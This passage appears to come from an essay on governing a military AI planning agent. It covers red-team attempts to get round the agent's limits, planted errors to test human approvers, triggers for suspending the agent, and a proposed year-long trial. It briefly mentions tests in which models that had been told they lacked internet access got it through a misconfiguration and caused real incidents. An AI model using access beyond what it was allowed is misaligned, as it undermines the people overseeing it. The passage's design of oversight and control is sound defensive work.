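3. The brigade repeats its tests. Engineers try to get round the new limits, evaluators run the agent many times on the same cases, and planners plant errors for the approvers to find. If the agent works with others, the brigade tests them together.
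4. The commander allows the change in one unit for a month. The old permissions return automatically at the end unless the commander renews the new ones.

The brigade should agree beforehand on what would make it narrow the agent's scope again, because people who have come to depend on a tool will find reasons to keep it. Any action outside the agent's permissions should suspend it immediately. The brigade should also restore the old limits if approvers catch a smaller share of planted errors than in the tests, if they review faster than anyone did in the tests, or if the supplier changes the model. Any approver should be able to narrow the scope on the spot, but only the commander should be able to widen it. An unnecessary suspension takes up some hours of staff work, whereas leaving a faulty agent running could lead to the loss of a convoy.

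Gathering the evidence can take a long time. Testing approvers on sixty planted errors takes 1,200 reviews. Approvers could complete these in about ten days if an agent proposed 118 targets a day, but a brigade that makes three resupply plans a day would need more than a year. By then, if METR's trend holds, new models would handle tasks about ten times as long, and the supplier might have withdrawn the version being tested. The brigade would have to pool its results with other units and obtain the right to keep one version of the model until the tests end.

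Nichols proposes a larger trial that would supply some of this evidence. About six officers would each lead a unit of ten people and many agents on real missions for a year. Each unit would record its model versions, mission orders, agent tasks and human interventions, which would show how often people had to step in. He would begin with intelligence and cyber operations, but cyber seems a risky place to start because a mistake can spread to other people's computers. Nichols mentions tests at Anthropic that caused real incidents after a misconfiguration gave the models internet access they had been told they lacked. Truck reservations would be safer, because an officer can cancel a wrong one with a phone call.

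Narrowing the agent's scope also requires people who can still do the planning themselves. Without them, the commander will hesitate to suspend the agent even when the agreed conditions for doing so are met. The staff could plan one convoy in ten by hand. This would take time every week, but it would keep the staff in practice and give the brigade a record of how good its own plans are.
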